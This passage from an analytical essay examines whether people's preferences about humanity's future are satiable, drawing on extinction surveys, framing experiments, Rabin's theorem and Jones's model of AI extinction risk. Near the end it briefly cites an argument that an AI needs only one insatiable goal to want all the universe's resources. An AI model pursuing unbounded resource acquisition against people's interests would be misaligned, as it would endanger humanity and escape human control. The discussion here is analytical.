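The first gap is the deaths of 80% of the world, and the second is the deaths of the other 20% plus the loss of the future. If every death counts equally, people who found extinction uniquely bad must have thought losing the utopian future was worse than the deaths of 60% of humanity, or about 4.6 billion people in 2019. Most people in the fourth version therefore placed a very high value on a long and happy future. Part of that value may have been for something other than happy lives, because they were also told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge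 and culture.

But the answers give only a minimum value, so researchers can use a study of this kind to identify people who care about the future at all, but not people who want it to be huge. In the fourth version, humanity recovers only to its original size, so the future at stake resembles common-sense utopia much more than a settled universe. Someone whose concern for scale has a low ceiling should find extinction uniquely bad in that version, and so should someone whose concern is linear. Yet the first person would never risk that future for a 50% chance at the galaxies, while the second would risk it for a far smaller chance.

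People's answers also changed a lot with the description. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert concludes that ordinary people's views of extinction may be relatively unstable, partly because the questions are hard and most people haven't thought much about them.

Outside such comparisons, people treat extinction as a serious problem. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* finds that people in the United States and China want society to spend much more on preventing it, based on five studies with 2,147 participants. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%.

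People may also want humanity to continue for reasons unrelated to how many people will ever live. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues report that people preferred a civilisation of 1 million people at a time lasting 300,000 years to one of 1 billion at a time lasting 300 years, even though both had the same total number of people and the same happiness. If this result holds up, many people would refuse the galactic gamble because common-sense utopia already gives them what they want, which is for humanity to last.

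### Gambling with lives

For decades, psychologists have asked people about gambles over smaller numbers of lives. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that a disease would kill 600 people unless the government acted. One programme would save 200 for certain. The other would have a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both would save 200 on average, so anyone who values lives linearly should be indifferent, but 72% chose the certain programme.

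Tversky and Kahneman gave other people the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. The second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. This time 78% chose the gamble.

Taken alone, the first result suggests that saving 200 people is worth more than a third as much as saving 600, so each extra life saved adds less value. The second suggests that 400 deaths are more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so each extra death adds less harm. But the outcomes are the same in both cases, so no single curve for the value of lives can produce both results.

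Across many replications of the experiment, the majority doesn't always switch sides, but people almost always gamble more when they read about deaths. A large replication with 36 groups of participants found an effect about half the size of the original. *Risky-choice framing effects result partly from mismatched option descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) attributes part of the effect to the description of the certain programme, which mentions only the people it saves in one version and only the people who die in the other.

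The galactic gamble would have the same problem. A survey could describe common-sense utopia as a wonderful future that the gamble would put at risk, or as the certain loss of 20 billion galaxies. If people responded as they did to the disease question, many would refuse the gamble in the first version and accept it in the second.

Shimizu and Udagawa, in *A re-examination of the effect of contextual group size on people's attitude*, report that Wang and his colleagues varied the number of people at risk and found participants more willing to gamble when the group was small, perhaps because they didn't want to choose who was left to die. With 6 or 60 people at risk, the wording often made no difference. Someone who valued lives linearly would be indifferent between the programmes whatever the size of the group, so these answers don't fit a linear preference either.

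Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara proposed that extra deaths seem to matter less and less because people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they remember. Small disasters are far more common than large ones, so a toll that rises from 10 to 100 comes to exceed many remembered tolls, while one that rises from 10,010 to 10,100 comes to exceed hardly any more. They changed people's willingness to gamble with lives by changing which death tolls they saw beforehand. People also gambled less in countries where disasters with high death tolls are more common. If the theory is right, these choices partly reflect what people have read in the news, and a curve fitted to them would differ between countries.

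### What a refusal could mean

If most people in a large survey refused the galactic gamble, that would not by itself show that they place little value on scale. They might have other reasons, and a different version of the question would reveal each one.

A dislike of risk itself can lead someone to refuse a gamble with a higher average payoff. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* gives the example of someone who prefers 30 units of a good for certain to a 50% chance of 100. Under expected utility theory, she should take the gamble if each unit is worth the same to her, since it gives 50 units on average. Under other theories of rational choice, she can give the chance of the better outcome less weight than its probability. If she squares the probability, a 50% chance counts as 25%, so the gamble is worth 25 units to her and she prefers the 30.

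If she values people linearly and squares the probability, she should still accept the galactic gamble at any chance better than about 1 in 45 billion. To refuse a coin toss for all the galaxies, she would have to raise the probability to the power of about 71, and then she would hardly ever take a risk in ordinary life. So if people with linear preferences refuse the coin toss, a dislike of risk can't explain it unless they dislike risks to humanity far more than any others.

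Risk aversion could also favor extinction, because a long future might be miserable, which makes survival a gamble too. *Longtermism, risk, and extinction* accepts that a total utilitarian who is averse enough to risk should fund efforts to hasten human extinction, but denies that everyone else should do the same.

People may also doubt that anyone could know that a plan has a 0.001% chance of success, or may treat any chance that small as zero. Law and colleagues found in later experiments that people's certainty about helping future generations affected how much they cared about those generations, and not the reverse. Such doubts are a good reason not to infer much from a refusal at 0.001%, but they don't apply to a coin toss.

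Finally, someone may refuse the gamble because she thinks she has no right to risk everyone's lives, however good the possible outcome. A doctor may not try a dangerous treatment on a patient who has refused it, even if the odds are good. *Longtermism, risk, and extinction* argues that a total utilitarian has no intrinsic reason to consider other people's attitudes to risk, even when the decision affects them. But most people aren't total utilitarians, and many believe they need other people's consent before putting them at risk.

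A different gamble could separate most of these reasons. Suppose that humanity can settle a million worlds for certain, or toss a coin and settle either 10 million worlds or one. All the worlds are equally happy, nobody dies, and humanity survives either way. Someone with linear preferences should toss the coin, which gives about 5 million worlds on average. Someone who squares the probability should also toss it, since they would still value the gamble at about 2.5 million worlds. Someone whose preferences have a low ceiling should take the certain million, because the other 9 million would add almost nothing. Distrust of tiny probabilities, the rule against staking lives, and fear of extinction can't explain that choice.

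## Would people want more if they thought harder?

Most of the answers so far came from people who had probably never considered such questions, so their reflective preferences, the ones they would form after careful thought, could be quite different. Someone who turns down a coin toss for ten million worlds after thinking for thirty seconds might accept it after thinking for a year, or might refuse it more firmly.

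### What careful thought would involve

In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed judging acts by whether an ideal observer would approve of them. This observer knows every nonmoral fact, vividly imagines everyone's experiences, and is impartial, calm and consistent. Peter Railton later suggested a more personal standard based on what a fully informed and rational version of you would want you to want in your actual circumstances.

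In 2004, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act on those wishes where they agree and do little where they conflict. If some people would, on reflection, want to fill the galaxies and others would want to leave them alone, the AI would have no clear instruction about scale.

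Idealisation of this kind could make wants harder to satisfy. Shoppers who couldn't tell whether 200,000 birds was a lot would know how many birds there are. People who pictured a crowded city would picture several roomy planets instead. Firth's observer would imagine the ten-billionth happy life as vividly as the first, so he wouldn't lose interest just because the numbers were too large to picture. But he would still have to decide how much that life adds to the others, which he couldn't do by imagining it vividly.

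Careful thought could also make people want less. A founder who works 80 hours a week for his second billion might realise that he is still trying to impress his dead father, and stop.

### Gut feelings and second thoughts

Caviola and colleagues tested whether thinking harder changes how people weigh numbers against happiness. They recruited 622 Americans online and asked them to compare a civilisation of 1,000 people at +100, the top of the happiness scale, with a larger but less happy one. They asked one group to answer quickly and follow their first gut reaction. They asked another to "think long and hard" and not to follow their gut blindly. Answers ran from 1 (definitely the small civilisation) to 7 (definitely the large one), with 4 meaning equally good. These are the averages for people who compared happy civilisations:

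| Larger civilisation | Its total happiness, compared with the small one's | Gut group | Reflection group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at +90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at +70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at +50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at +50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at +50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

The reflection group leaned further towards the larger civilisation in every row, and at +70 their average crossed the midpoint. They still preferred 1,000 people in bliss to a billion people at +50.

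The last three rows matter most for satiability, because only the number of people changes. Between 100,000 people and a billion, the average rose by 0.20 points in the gut group and 0.27 in the reflection group. Reflection made participants more willing to give up some average happiness for a larger population, but hardly more sensitive to how much larger it was. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may require a minimum average happiness, somewhere above 50, no matter how large the population is. Participants may also have felt that 100,000 people was enough, or been unable to picture a billion. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

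The effect of reflection was also small. The instruction moved group averages by around half a point, while individual answers typically differed from their group's average by about two points. The instruction accounted for only about 2% of the variation in answers. Some of the effect may have come from the wording, which warned people that they might end up disagreeing with their gut reaction. Reflection may also have made people less sure, which would pull averages towards 4. That fits the bottom three rows but not the top one, where the average moved away from 4. Each person received only one of the two instructions, so the study compared two groups and did not measure whether individuals changed their minds.

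Many people didn't understand the scale. When Caviola and colleagues asked how someone at 0 would feel, 159 people gave a wrong answer. Of these, 96 said extremely unhappy and 46 said extremely happy. Caviola and colleagues excluded all 159, and report the same pattern of results with them included. But if people who misread the scale answered much like everyone else, the others may not have been using it very precisely either.

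### Adding people who never meet anyone else

In the first experiment, a larger population always meant that everyone was less happy. In a second experiment, with 482 people, the additional population did not make anyone else less happy. One civilisation had 1,000 people at a happiness level of +100. The other had 1,000 people at +100 and another 1,000 at +10, +50 or +90, who lived so far away that the two groups would never meet. All participants had agreed that any life above 0 is worth living. On the total view the larger civilisation is always better, and on the average view it is always worse.

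The gut group averaged 2.71, 3.11 and 4.17 for extra people at +10, +50 and +90, and the reflection group averaged 3.39, 3.86 and 4.48. So reflection again moved people towards the higher total, but the reflection group still tended to prefer a world without the extra thousand people at +10.

The results for unhappy people are stranger. Given a choice between 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable, and the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at −90, both groups preferred the second on average. They chose to add a thousand people in terrible agony because it raised average happiness. Yet when Caviola and colleagues asked directly whether it is good or bad for such people to come into existence, the average answer was bad. Here, 35% of people contradicted themselves by rejecting the extra people in principle but favouring them in the example. In the happy version, 27% made the opposite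 mistake, welcoming extra happy people in principle but preferring the civilisation without them.

On any of the accounts above, careful thought would remove contradictions like these. So even the reflection group's answers are far from reflective preferences. This is unsurprising, since the task was online and paid 40 cents.

Caviola and colleagues also warn that reflection may not always favour totals. Their first experiment stated each civilisation's happiness level, but participants had to multiply to get the total. If a survey stated the totals and left people to work out the averages, gut feelings might favour the total, and further thought might then move people towards the average.

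### People who have thought about it for years

Professional philosophers have had much more time to reflect. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked them 100 questions in 2020, but none was about how many people there should be. Their planning document, *PhilPapers Survey 2020* (2020), lists the non-identity problem among the topics they considered and left out. The non-identity problem is the puzzle of whether an act can wrong people who would never have existed without it.

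The most relevant question they asked was whether philosophers would choose immortality. About 45% would and 41% wouldn't, although some who refused may simply fear being unable to stop living. Bernard Williams defended refusing in a 1973 essay, where he argued that anyone who lived long enough would run out of the desires that make going on worthwhile. But Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) finds nothing incoherent in wanting 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000.

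Bourget and Chalmers also compared the answers of philosophers who took both this survey and a similar one in 2009. On most questions, the balance of opinion among them moved by less than two points in eleven years. Support for consequentialism, the theory that judges acts by their results, fell by about four points, one of the larger changes. People who hold the total view are often consequentialists, so another decade of professional thought doesn't seem to have pushed philosophers towards the total view. This is weak evidence, since a philosopher can hold the total view about which outcomes are best without being a consequentialist, and changes in opposite directions cancel out in the overall figures.

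Parfit probably thought about population size for longer than anyone, and he spent much of that time trying to avoid what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. The total view ranks populations by the sum of their welfare, so two trillion people at +1, whose lives are barely worth living, are better than 10 billion people at +100 (two trillion points against one trillion). Parfit found this very hard to accept and was still looking for a way around it in his last papers. In 2021, 29 researchers jointly argued that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They weren't endorsing the total view, and experts still disagree about it.

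Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, think about the distant future more than most people do. In the survey by Schubert and colleagues, people from effective altruism and extinction-risk groups were about four times as likely as the public to find extinction uniquely bad. But people join such groups because they already care about these issues, so the gap may have existed before they thought harder about them.

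Selection probably doesn't fully explain the gap. A short description of a very long and good future closed most of it for the British public, so much of the gap seems to depend on what people have in mind when they answer. But the question was about losing the future, and someone who wants humanity to survive may not care how large it becomes. A better test would randomly assign students to a course on population ethics and ask them about scale before and after.

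A commenter on *the psychology of population ethics*, an online discussion of Caviola's study, asks whether philosophers may discount the views of people who contradict themselves and haven't studied the subject. Discounting contradictory views is reasonable, but studying the subject has selection effects. Students who find the question absurd drop the course, and those who stay learn the arguments that interest their teachers.

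Experts can also interpret the same evidence differently. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill cited Caviola's study as finding that people were as positive about creating a happy person as they were negative about creating an unhappy one. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* objects that this is true of only one survey question. As reported earlier, participants who judged whole populations in some of the study's other experiments gave suffering more weight than happiness.

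We could also treat history as a long period of collective reflection. Over the past two centuries, people in many countries have come to reject slavery and accept equal rights for women, but hardly anyone has come to think we need more people. Forethought calculates that if American fertility had never fallen below four children per woman, the country would now have over a billion people. On the total view, the shift to smaller families was arguably an enormous loss, but few people regret it.

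Forethought also gives a reason not to put much weight on this history. Slaves and women campaigned for themselves, but people who never exist can't, so even if scale did matter, we wouldn't expect the usual kind of moral progress to reveal it.

### Does consistency make people harder to please?

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that there is little reason to expect people's moral views to become easier to satisfy, even after much more reflection. They think it is surprisingly hard to state a plausible view that is easily satisfied.

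Someone who thinks common-sense utopia is nearly as good as the future could be, because value has a low ceiling, has to decide how suffering counts. If she scores happiness and suffering separately, a single miserable star system can ruin the future, as the first section explained. She could instead subtract the suffering from the happiness before applying the ceiling. But then a future with a million galaxies of happy lives exactly balanced by a million galaxies of miserable ones is no better than extinction, and adding a single common-sense utopia around one more star makes it a mostly-great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that hard to believe, and so would most people.

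Their argument counts against this woman's view, but it doesn't show that she would end up wanting more. A linear view has consequences that are at least as hard to accept, such as giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.001% chance of a near-best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that linear views can seem fanatical, and that this is one motive for adopting a ceiling. Someone who started with a linear view and thought harder might therefore end up with a bounded one.

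A person can also be hard to please without wanting more resources. If the woman decides to score happiness and suffering separately, few futures would meet her standards, because she becomes extremely demanding about preventing misery. But her preference for happy people is still satiable, since one solar system of them gives her most of the happiness she wants.

Moorhouse and MacAskill make a different kind of argument with their comparison to the hedonic treadmill, introduced in the first section. If we lived in common-sense utopia, we might agree that life had greatly improved and still see vast room for improvement. So we may be wrong to think now that such a world would be nearly the best possible.

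Rising expectations don't always reflect better judgement. Someone who learns about wine may stop enjoying the cheap bottles she used to like. Perhaps she has discovered that they were never much good, or has just lost a pleasure. The treadmill makes our wants less satiable on reflection only if people in utopia expect more because they have learned what is better.

Even then, the flaws they noticed would probably be in their own lives, such as illness or a lack of purpose. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves say that people today don't find it at all intuitive that adding people who would be glad to be alive makes a society better, other things being equal. So we might expect people in utopia to want better lives, but not necessarily more galaxies.

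### Is there one place to end up?

All of this assumes that careful thought would lead a person to a definite answer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that it might not, because there are many ways to idealise someone and nothing singles out one of them as correct.

Caviola's contradictory respondents show how this could work. Suppose a woman says it is good for extra happy people to exist, but prefers the civilisation without them. She could resolve the contradiction by keeping her principle and changing her choice, which would lead her to welcome the extra thousand people and perhaps another galaxy of them. She could also resolve it by trusting her reaction to the example and changing the principle, in which case she might decide that numbers hardly matter. Whether her reflective preferences are satiable depends on which judgement she gives up, and she can't decide that by learning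 more about the two civilisations.

A Forethought essay makes a similar point about differences between people. Two friends who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after 100 miles. The essay compares moral reflection partly to a random walk. If every step were random, the typical distance between two people would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart. People who agree about scale now might not agree after thinking for a thousand years.

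A single person's conclusions can also reverse. MacAskill once thought that, if humanity survives, the future would on average be worth less than 1% of what it could be. Some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and analysing them further lowered it to between 5% and 10%. This is a forecast rather than a preference, but it illustrates how early reflection can be a poor guide to where further reflection leads.

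Careful thinkers would be more likely to agree if there were moral facts to discover. About 62% of the philosophers in the 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that such facts exist. Forethought agrees that realism makes convergence more likely, but expects that the true moral view would seem alien to most people, who might not act on it even if they came to believe it. Realism could also be true whether or not the moral facts favour scale.

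Without an agreed endpoint for reflection, we have no grounds for treating a considered rejection of scale as a failure to reflect. Suppose a man has done the arithmetic and accepts that a distant civilisation would be uncrowded and happy, but still says that he wants humanity to last and its people to flourish, and that one solar system is enough for that. We could fairly call his answer unreflective if he had miscounted, pictured the distant civilisation as a slum or contradicted himself. Otherwise, his answer is as reflective as that of someone who considers the same facts and wants all 20 billion galaxies. Either of them may have judged badly, by being too easily satisfied or too easily impressed by large numbers.

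Many people may not want their idealised selves to decide for them. Forethought gives the example of buying your partner a birthday present. After years of ethical reflection, you might conclude that you can't justify caring more about your partner than about a stranger, and decide to spend the money differently. Most of us would buy the present anyway. Forethought suspects that most people today would find the idea of such reflection confusing, expect it not to change their views, or see their reflective self as an "undesirably alien creature". Someone who is happy with one solar system might refuse to reflect for a million years if she learned that doing so would make her want every galaxy.

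## Can preferences measured at everyday scales be carried to cosmic ones?

Even after years of reflection, a person has only everyday experience to help her judge how many galaxies she wants, and researchers are similarly limited. Killingsworth's mood surveys compared household incomes from $15,000 to $250,000, a range of about four doublings, while spreading from one star to every star we could ever reach would take about 71 doublings. To extend the survey results to cosmic scales, we have to choose a curve that fits the observed range and assume that it continues.

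### Curves that fit the same data

Many curves fit. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla value resources in slightly different ways, where c is the amount they have in multiples of present consumption:

- Ana's utility is ln(c).
- Ben's is ln(c) + c/1,000,000, so he also has a tiny linear want.
- Carla's is ln(c) − ln(1 + c/1,000,000), which levels off at about 13.8.

| Resources, in multiples of today's | Ana | Ben | Carla |
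|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 14.8 | 13.1 |
| 1 billion | 20.7 | 1,021 | 13.8 |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 27.6 | 1,000,028 | 13.8 |

Over the four doublings in the mood data, Ben's linear term would change the median person's mood by about 0.00003 points out of 100. No survey could detect that, or distinguish Carla from Ana. But the three should choose differently between a certain thousandfold increase in resources and a gamble that gives 10<sup>12</sup> times today's resources if it succeeds and no increase if it fails. Ana should want at least a 25% chance of success and Carla at least 50%, while Ben should accept seven in a million.

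The giving test described earlier can rule out a strong linear concern for strangers, but not one as weak as Ben's. If Ben's linear want is a concern for strangers, he should cap his own spending at some point, but for someone now living on $50,000 a year, the cap would be $50 billion a year. Even someone worth $200 billion who spent 4% of it a year would value the next dollar only 16% more with Ben's curve than with Ana's, so most people could be like Ben without anyone knowing.

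Economists usually choose a curve with a constant η because it is simple to work with, but that simplicity is not evidence that the curve holds at 10<sup>12</sup>.

### Rabin's coin toss

Extrapolation can also fail because people's small choices have a different cause from the one we assumed. Suppose a woman would turn down a coin toss that either loses her $100 or wins her $110, however rich she is, as plenty of people would. Suppose also that she follows expected utility theory, so her only reason is that each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, proves that she must then also turn down a coin toss that either loses her $1,000 or wins her any sum, even a trillion dollars.

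We can see roughly why by following the value of a dollar. Her refusal means the $110 she might win is worth no more to her than the $100 she might lose. Each dollar she might win is therefore worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as each dollar she might lose. Because the value of a dollar always falls as she gets richer, the last dollar she might win is worth at most 10/11 as much as the last dollar she might lose, and those two dollars are $210 apart. She would refuse the same toss if she were $210 richer, and again after another $210, so the value of a dollar falls by at least an eleventh every $210.

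Once she is $10,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth about 1% of what it is worth to her now. Even an unlimited prize would be worth no more to her than $2,310 (11 × $210) would be if every dollar kept its present value. Each dollar she loses is worth more to her than the last, so by this rough calculation losing $1,700 would hurt her more than any prize could please her. Rabin's exact proof lowers that loss to $1,000.

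Nobody is like that, so she must be refusing the small toss for some other reason. If she has $1 million to spend over her lifetime, the curvature of her utility could explain her refusal only if η were about 900, compared with 1.26 in the satisfaction surveys. Rabin thinks the real reason is loss aversion, which means disliking a loss more than one likes an equal gain. Loss aversion also explains why some people would refuse one toss that loses $100 or wins $200 but accept a hundred of them. The hundred tosses win $5,000 on average, with only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall.

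The theorem assumes that people judge gambles by their total wealth. Some economists object that people may judge them by the change in their income instead, in which case the absurd result doesn't follow. That may save expected utility theory, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to extrapolate, because we could then learn little from small gambles about how people value wealth as a whole. The result also doesn't depend on the woman refusing at every level of wealth. Suppose she refuses to risk $100 to win $105 on a coin toss whenever she has less than $350,000, and we know only that extra dollars never become more valuable above that. With $340,000, she must still refuse a coin toss in which she would either lose $4,000 or win $635,670.

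The same arithmetic applies to lives. Suppose a man would refuse, at any population size, a coin toss that either kills 100 happy people or creates 110. If he refuses only because extra lives have diminishing value, he must also refuse a coin toss that either kills 1,000 people or creates 20 billion galaxies full of happy people. But he probably refuses because he thinks gambling with people's lives is wrong, and in that case we can't use his answer to draw a curve for the value of population. His returns to population may still diminish, but a steep curve fitted to small gambles can't be used at large scales.

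### One life and many lives

Even a perfectly measured curve for one person's consumption would not tell us how much additional people are worth. Suppose N people share R units of resources equally and each gets utility u(R/N). On the total view, the value is

N × u(R/N)

Suppose N people share resources R equally and each gets value u(R/N), so the total value is N × u(R/N). If N is fixed, the total has the same diminishing returns as each person's own curve. If N can grow with R, we can keep each person's share at some amount r. Then N = R/r and the total is R × u(r)/r, so doubling the resources doubles the total value.

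For example, if u is the natural logarithm and a life on 1 unit of resources is just neutral, the best share is about 2.72 units per person.

| Resources | Total if 100 people share them | Total if the population is the best size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 230 | 368 |
| 2,000 | 300 | 736 |
| 1 million | 921 | about 368,000 |

Total wellbeing can keep growing in proportion to resources even if each person's wellbeing has a ceiling. Suppose a person with r units of resources has wellbeing 1 − 1/r, which never exceeds 1. Total wellbeing is then highest when resources are divided into shares of 2 units per person, and it equals a quarter of total resources, however large they get. An online post, *Logarithms and Total Utilitarianism*, explains that the best share depends on diminishing returns, which favour more people with less each, and on the resources needed to raise each new person to a neutral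 life, which favour fewer people.

So the faster extra consumption loses its value, the better it looks on the total view to add people instead. Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025) applied this to economic history and estimated that, on average across countries since 1960, a 1% rise in population has counted for as much as a nearly 3% rise in everyone's consumption. By this measure, the world's welfare has grown by more than 6% a year, compared with 2% for consumption per person.

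Someone who holds the total view should conclude this, but that isn't evidence that many people hold the total view. On the average view, the value of the same resources is u(R/N), so a small, rich population is best. An η of 1.26 is compatible with both views.

### How much risk is infinite wealth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) used a utility curve for consumption to work out how large a risk of human extinction we should accept from AI that might also make people enormously richer.

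In his model, a year of life gives a person

u(c) = ū + c<sup>1−η</sup> / (1 − η)

with ln(c) in place of the second term when η is 1. Being dead scores 0, and the constant ū (u-bar) sets how much it is worth to be alive at all. Jones chose ū to match what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of dying, which implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average American consumes in a year.

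If η is 2, a year of life today scores 6 and the ceiling is 7. Infinite consumption would then raise the value of life by only a sixth. If incomes would otherwise stay where they are, it would be worth at most a 1 in 7 risk of death. Jones assumes that incomes would otherwise grow by 2% a year, which makes the gamble less attractive, because people would get much of the gain anyway. He derived a formula for the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking for immediate infinite consumption:

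largest risk = 1 / [1 + (η − 1)v] × 1 / [1 + (η − 1)g/d]

Here v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, g is ordinary growth, and d is the rate at which the model discounts the future. In Jones's main case, g and d are both 2%. This is how the answer changes with η and v:

| η | v = 3 | v = 6 | v = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 83% | 73% | 60% |
| 1.26 | 45% | 31% | 19% |
| 2 | 13% | 7% | 4% |
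| 3 | 5% | 3% | 1% |

The choice of η matters much more than the value of life, especially when η is near 1. Across the 95% confidence interval from the pooled satisfaction surveys, 1.16 to 1.37, the acceptable extinction risk falls from 44% to 23%. At an η of 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that economists mostly study values above 1. Rejecting a curve because it leads to crazy gambles is reasonable, but the ceiling then comes from our intuitions about those gambles, so we can't use the model as evidence that people's preferences have one.

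Ben's linear term would also overturn Jones's result. If a millionth of c were added to Jones's utility function, infinite consumption would again justify any risk short of certainty, whatever the value of η.

The result still depends heavily on η when the possible gain is finite. In a simpler version of the model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. Society should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 1% risk then cancels out the benefit of 10% growth. At η = 1, this happens after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the cumulative risk of extinction is one in three. At η = 2, it happens after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the cumulative risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not use the AI even at η = 1, because a year of life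 is already worth more than five times a year's consumption. Jones says that these risk figures are "completely made up".

Jones also considers the case where AI halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100. The largest acceptable risk at η = 2 then rises from 7% to 30%. He explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units". Extra consumption adds little once utility nears its ceiling, but an extra year of life counts in full however many years people already have. With much less discounting of the future, the acceptable risk rises to 91% with longer lives and falls to 3% without them.

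Jones's model has sharply diminishing returns to consumption but no diminishing returns to life. If AI allowed ten times as many equally happy people to live, adding up welfare in the same way would justify a 90% risk of extinction, even if nobody got richer. Jones doesn't discuss this case, and the conclusion doesn't fit the survey answers, in which people hardly cared whether a happy civilisation had 1 billion or 10 billion people. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equally bad as the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the first worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

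### A ceiling on the value of the whole universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that someone with diminishing returns to the number of happy people may still have to treat galaxies as if her preferences were linear. On leading theories of cosmology, the universe is far larger than the part we can see, and may be infinite, so it probably contains a vast number of other civilisations. If she cares about the value of the universe as a whole, then humanity can change only a tiny fraction of what she cares about. A smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range, so each extra galaxy would add about as much value as the last.

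Say that she values the total number of happy beings logarithmically, and that others already fill a thousand times as many galaxies as humanity could ever reach. Our last galaxy would raise the total by a tiny fraction, as our first did, and would be worth 99.9% as much as the first. A curve with a ceiling would give nearly the same result. Even if the others filled only as many galaxies as we could, humanity would need 41% of the reachable galaxies to achieve half the value that all of them would bring. (If her preference were completely satiated, though, and the others had already satisfied it, nothing humanity did would matter to her.)

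Something similar happens to people who hold the average view, who would otherwise see no value in a second, equally happy galaxy. Suppose there are 10<sup>30</sup> other beings whose happiness averages +10, and humanity adds people at +100. Each new person raises the universal average by about 90/10<sup>30</sup>, so a million galaxies of them raise it about a million times as much as one galaxy does. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that many views which don't simply add up the value of each life behave like ones that do when enough beings exist whom our choices can't affect. They argue that the real number of such beings may be large enough for this to matter in practice. But on the average view, adding humans makes things worse if those other beings are happier than the humans would be.

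Another version of the argument relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which reality contains a huge number of equally real branches. What happens in our branch barely changes the total number of happy people across all of them, so returns within our branch should be nearly linear. Critics reply that people in other branches who resemble us will make the same decisions for the same reasons, so a choice made here matters more than its effects in our branch suggest.

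They also point out that it matters what decides a gamble. If a quantum event decides the toss, humanity wins in about half of the branches, and the total across all of them is practically certain, so someone with a ceiling has no reason to refuse. But if the outcome depends on a fact that is the same in every branch, such as whether a particular machine can destroy a planet, all the branches win or lose together, and her ceiling gives her a reason to be cautious. Most real gambles with humanity's future probably involve both kinds of uncertainty.

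The main way to avoid the argument is to care only about the difference humanity makes, not about the rest of the universe. A person with this preference can think that common-sense utopia is most of what we could hope to add, however many aliens there are. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider such views implausible, partly because of a problem that *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) describes. Suppose the universe will contain either 5 billion or 15 billion happy beings, with equal odds. You can do something that would add 11 billion in the first case and remove 9 billion in the second, leaving 16 billion or 6 billion. An even chance of 16 or 6 is better than an even chance of 15 or 5. But a cautious person who looks only at the difference they make might refuse, because they face an even chance of adding 11 billion or removing 9 billion.

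When many people reason this way, they can also defeat their own purposes. Suppose a hundred people each refuse a separate favourable gamble on the world's behalf because it might do harm. If they had all accepted, they would almost certainly have done a lot of good between them.

These are good objections to difference-making as a form of benevolence, but they are weak evidence about what people want. People often care about the difference they themselves make. A donor who feels warm glow values her own gift, and her motive doesn't become linear just because strangers have given billions. It is also hard to believe that many people would respond to distant aliens as the universe-wide argument requires. On that argument, someone who refuses to bet common-sense utopia on a coin toss for all the galaxies would have to accept the bet once astronomers found that the rest of the universe was full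 of happy civilisations. She might find extinction a little less terrible, since happy life would carry on elsewhere, but few people would see the discovery as a reason to gamble with humanity, though nobody has asked them.

### Adding satiable and insatiable wants

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that one insatiable want is enough to make a whole set of wants insatiable, in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but she won't start hoarding oxygen once she has enough air. If she also wants to make the world better, and always sees some way to do it, her wants as a whole are never fully satisfied. Similarly, they argue, an AI with many goals needs only one that doesn't satiate to have a use for all the resources in the universe.

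The argument is valid, but it doesn't show how much of the future's value depends on insatiable wants. Suppose that 99% of the value a woman sees in the best possible future comes from things one solar system can provide, such as health, freedom and good company, and 1% comes from having as many happy people as possible. She will always want another galaxy, and will take one if she gives up nothing for it. But common-sense utopia already gives her 99% of what she could get, so she would refuse to take more than a 1% risk of extinction for the rest. For a second woman, the insatiable part is 60% of the value, so common-sense utopia is worth only 40% to her. Both women have insatiable wants in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, but only the second would lose most of the value by stopping at one solar system.

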